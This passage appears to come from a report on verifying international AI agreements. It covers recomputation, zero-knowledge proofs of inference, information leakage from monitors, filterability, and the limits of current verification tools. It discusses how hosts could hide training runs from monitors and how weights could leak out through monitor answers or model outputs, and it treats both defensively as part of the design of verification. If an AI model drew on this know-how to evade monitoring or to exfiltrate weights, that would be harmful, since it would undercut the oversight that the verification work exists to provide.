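Sampling reduces the computation a check requires. As with racks, if 1 percent of the records are false, 300 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Suppose a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on H100s has 100,000 records. Rerunning 300 stretches of the run would take about 8,700 chip-days, or nine days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s.

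The host would pay more for storage, because each record of a trillion-weight model takes at least a terabyte, so 100,000 records take at least 100 petabytes. It could save only 10,000 records, but each stretch between records would then be ten times longer, and the same cluster would need almost three months to check 300 stretches.

Rerunning the same computation may not give exactly the same result, because chips round numbers and do not always add them in the same order. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Such differences can build up over billions of calculations, so the checker has to allow some mismatch without accepting results from a different model.

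*TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for inference. Its method makes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, designed so that nearly equal calculations have nearly equal fingerprints. In the paper's tests, the method identified every unauthorized change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Comparing long stretches of training is harder because rounding errors carry over from each step to the next.

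Recomputation confirms that the declared work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. The checker also needs power readings or other evidence to compare the declared total with what the site could have done.

The other difficulty is the trusted facility, since the company's weights, code and data all have to enter it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes mutually trusted computing infrastructure as hard to achieve. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a design meant to require less trust. Network taps make commitments to the traffic between chips, and the host keeps the readable record. The checker can later ask the host to put a random part of that record into a secure evaluation environment, which produces a result in a format both sides have agreed on. Both sides rely on this environment to report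 accurately and, for the host's sake, to keep everything else inside.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers at several other institutions released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a particular language model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

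The company publishes a *commitment*, a file that fixes the weights without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt, the company's software also produces a proof that the committed model gives that answer. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can run a program to check the proof.

Systems of this kind usually turn the calculation into equations between polynomials, which the checker tests at random points. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can be equal at no more than $d$ points. If the checker chooses from $q$ possible points, a false equation passes a single test with probability at most

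$$\frac{d}{q}$$

If $d$ were a trillion and $q$ were 10<sup>38</sup>, the probability would be at most 10<sup>-26</sup>. The software adds random numbers so that the tested points reveal nothing about the weights.

The proofs used to be far too expensive for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures for FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights:

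| Step | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| **Committing to the weights** | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| **Making proofs** | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| **Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens** | 18.78 megabytes |
| **Checking that proof** | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| **Overhead compared with ordinary inference** | About 72 times per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

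An operator that proved every answer would need about 72 times as much computing for the proofs as for the answers. Proving only one answer in a thousand would add about 7 percent. The operator would have to commit to all its answers before the checker chose which ones to test. Checking 1,000 answers would take about 15 minutes with 24 threads, each working on a separate proof.

FlashProve proves that a model's answers were computed correctly, but it does not yet cover training. If proofs of training had the same overhead, proving all of a two-week training run at Omaha would take the site almost three years, so a checker would again have to rely on samples.

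With a zero-knowledge proof, the two sides don't have to trust each other's chips, but they do have to trust the mathematics and the software. FlashProve uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that the protocol rejects false statements and keeps the weights secret. It also includes a verifier written in Lean, which agreed with the faster everyday verifier on every test proof. But it does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The software that makes the proofs has not been formally checked in this way. This matters mainly to the host, because a mistake in that software could leak information about the weights even if the verifier worked perfectly.

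A proof also covers only what someone can write down as a calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers claims that need outside judgment, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test of a new drug. Earlier research had shown limits on how quickly anyone can check such claims, even when nothing has to be kept secret. A rule that allowed only models an expert panel considered safe could face the same limits. A proof could show that the answers the panel read came from a committed model, but the panel would still have to read them.

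### How much does a yes-or-no answer reveal?

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. If a monitor gave the other government one answer a day, it would pass on at most 365 bits a year. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each contains eight trillion bits. Even if a corrupted monitor used every answer to smuggle out part of the model, copying it would take

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{365}\approx 2.2\times10^{10}\ \text{years}$$

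or about 22 billion years. Ordinary use of the model is a much larger leak. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, in *Defending against model weight exfiltration*, put the text leaving inference servers at around a terabyte a day, about the size of the whole model. They propose recomputing answers to catch hidden data in them.

But small secrets fit into very few bits. Suppose the daily question is whether the site is carrying out a large training run, and the site does one such run a year. There are 365 × 364 / 2 = 66,430 possible pairs of different start and end days, and 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. The answers would reveal how long the company trained its new model and roughly when to expect it. After a few years, a rival could see whether the company was speeding up.

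The parties can reduce this leak by asking a better question. If the question is whether the site obeyed the rules today, a host that complies gives the same answer every day, whatever it is training. An answer that the other government already considered 99 percent likely gives it only

$$-\log_2 0.99\approx 0.0145\ \text{bits}$$

of new information, or about five bits a year if it is equally sure each day. The neutron test for warheads is based on a similar idea, because every honest comparison produces a result that the inspector already expects. This works well for a cap on training. It works less well for an agreement to declare large runs, where the schedule is exactly what the host has promised to disclose.

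The number of bits in a longer message is also a poor guide to its safety. About 53,000 FlashProve proofs would take up as much space as a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight, yet they should reveal nothing about the weights if the software works correctly. But a rival could learn a lot about a cluster from a short list of its failed chips.

### Filterability

Daley therefore requires what he calls *filterability*, which is more than a promise that inspectors will ignore what they do not need. The evidence of compliance must be separable from other information, both technically and in how the institution handles it, and the host must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed.

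Before a system goes into use, its technical body would have to state what each mechanism can reveal and test that claim against a defined opponent. The tests would have to cover repeated queries as well as single answers, because the opponent may ask the same question many times and combine the answers with other information.

The methods meet this requirement to different degrees. In a zero-knowledge protocol, the host can know in advance, under stated assumptions, what the exchange will reveal. Recomputation brings a lot of secret material into the facility, but the host can read the agreed result before it leaves. A memory snapshot or a recording of network traffic is much harder to filter once it has left the building.

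The minimal-disclosure research Daley cites, on six small verification tasks, is encouraging because it lets researchers treat leakage as something to measure, like missed violations and false alarms.

### Who builds the device?

American and Chinese companies would each be wary of connecting a device from the other country to their clusters. Choosing devices at random from a batch and letting each side take some apart would help, as it does with warhead detectors. But a modern chip has billions of transistors, so it is much harder to examine than a 1970s processor. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem because inspectors would need a way to scan a chip's layout and confirm that it matches the published design.

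*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the parties can avoid the problem. In the design it shares with *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, several systems repeat the same calculation and check each other, while people monitor the equipment physically. Both sides need to trust only simple analog parts that they can inspect, such as an optical splitter, which divides the light in a fiber and contains no software.

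The design also aims to make any evasion either very likely to be detected or too small to matter, so it does not need to catch every small violation. Suppose a monitor has a 5 percent chance of detecting a forbidden run on any given day. If the days are independent, it has a 95 percent chance of detecting a run that lasts 60 days. That chance is lower if the same flaw hides the run every day.

Companies have started building parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the hardware firm's pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat Lucid's monitors and publishes the results, including failures. Such tests are probably more useful than demonstrations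 by a monitor's designers, who may not think of every attack. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation and sensors at a meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

### What an agreement could use today

Much of the recent work concerns agreements that would allow inference but no training. Verifiers would only need to confirm that chips were running permitted models. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against relying on this option alone. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is technically harder, but it would let some training continue, which may make an agreement easier to accept.

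Even inference-only checks need high accuracy. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three conditions, at least one of which a system would have to meet before its author felt confident that it would slow training substantially:

- It accounts for more than 95 percent of computation.
- It wipes the chips' memory every few minutes.
- It cuts the room for hidden data in the model's answers to below 0.01 percent.

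The author knew of no prototype that met any of the conditions. The best power-meter result on A100s, 5.9 percent, comes close to meeting the condition on computation, but only under the tightest restrictions. At Omaha, 5 percent of capacity is still about 10,000 H100s.

Records of how a company uses its chips could come sooner. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly any restriction short of switching off the chips needs this information, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

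The scheme reveals more than a yes-or-no answer would, because a competitor could learn a company's priorities from the totals. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar system and concede that its basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think further measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, an error of that size would be 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about seven weeks.

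The technical tools are therefore not ready to police a strict limit between hostile states. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require states to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centers to run again while the treaty was in force, so governments could stop training without cutting off everyone who uses AI.
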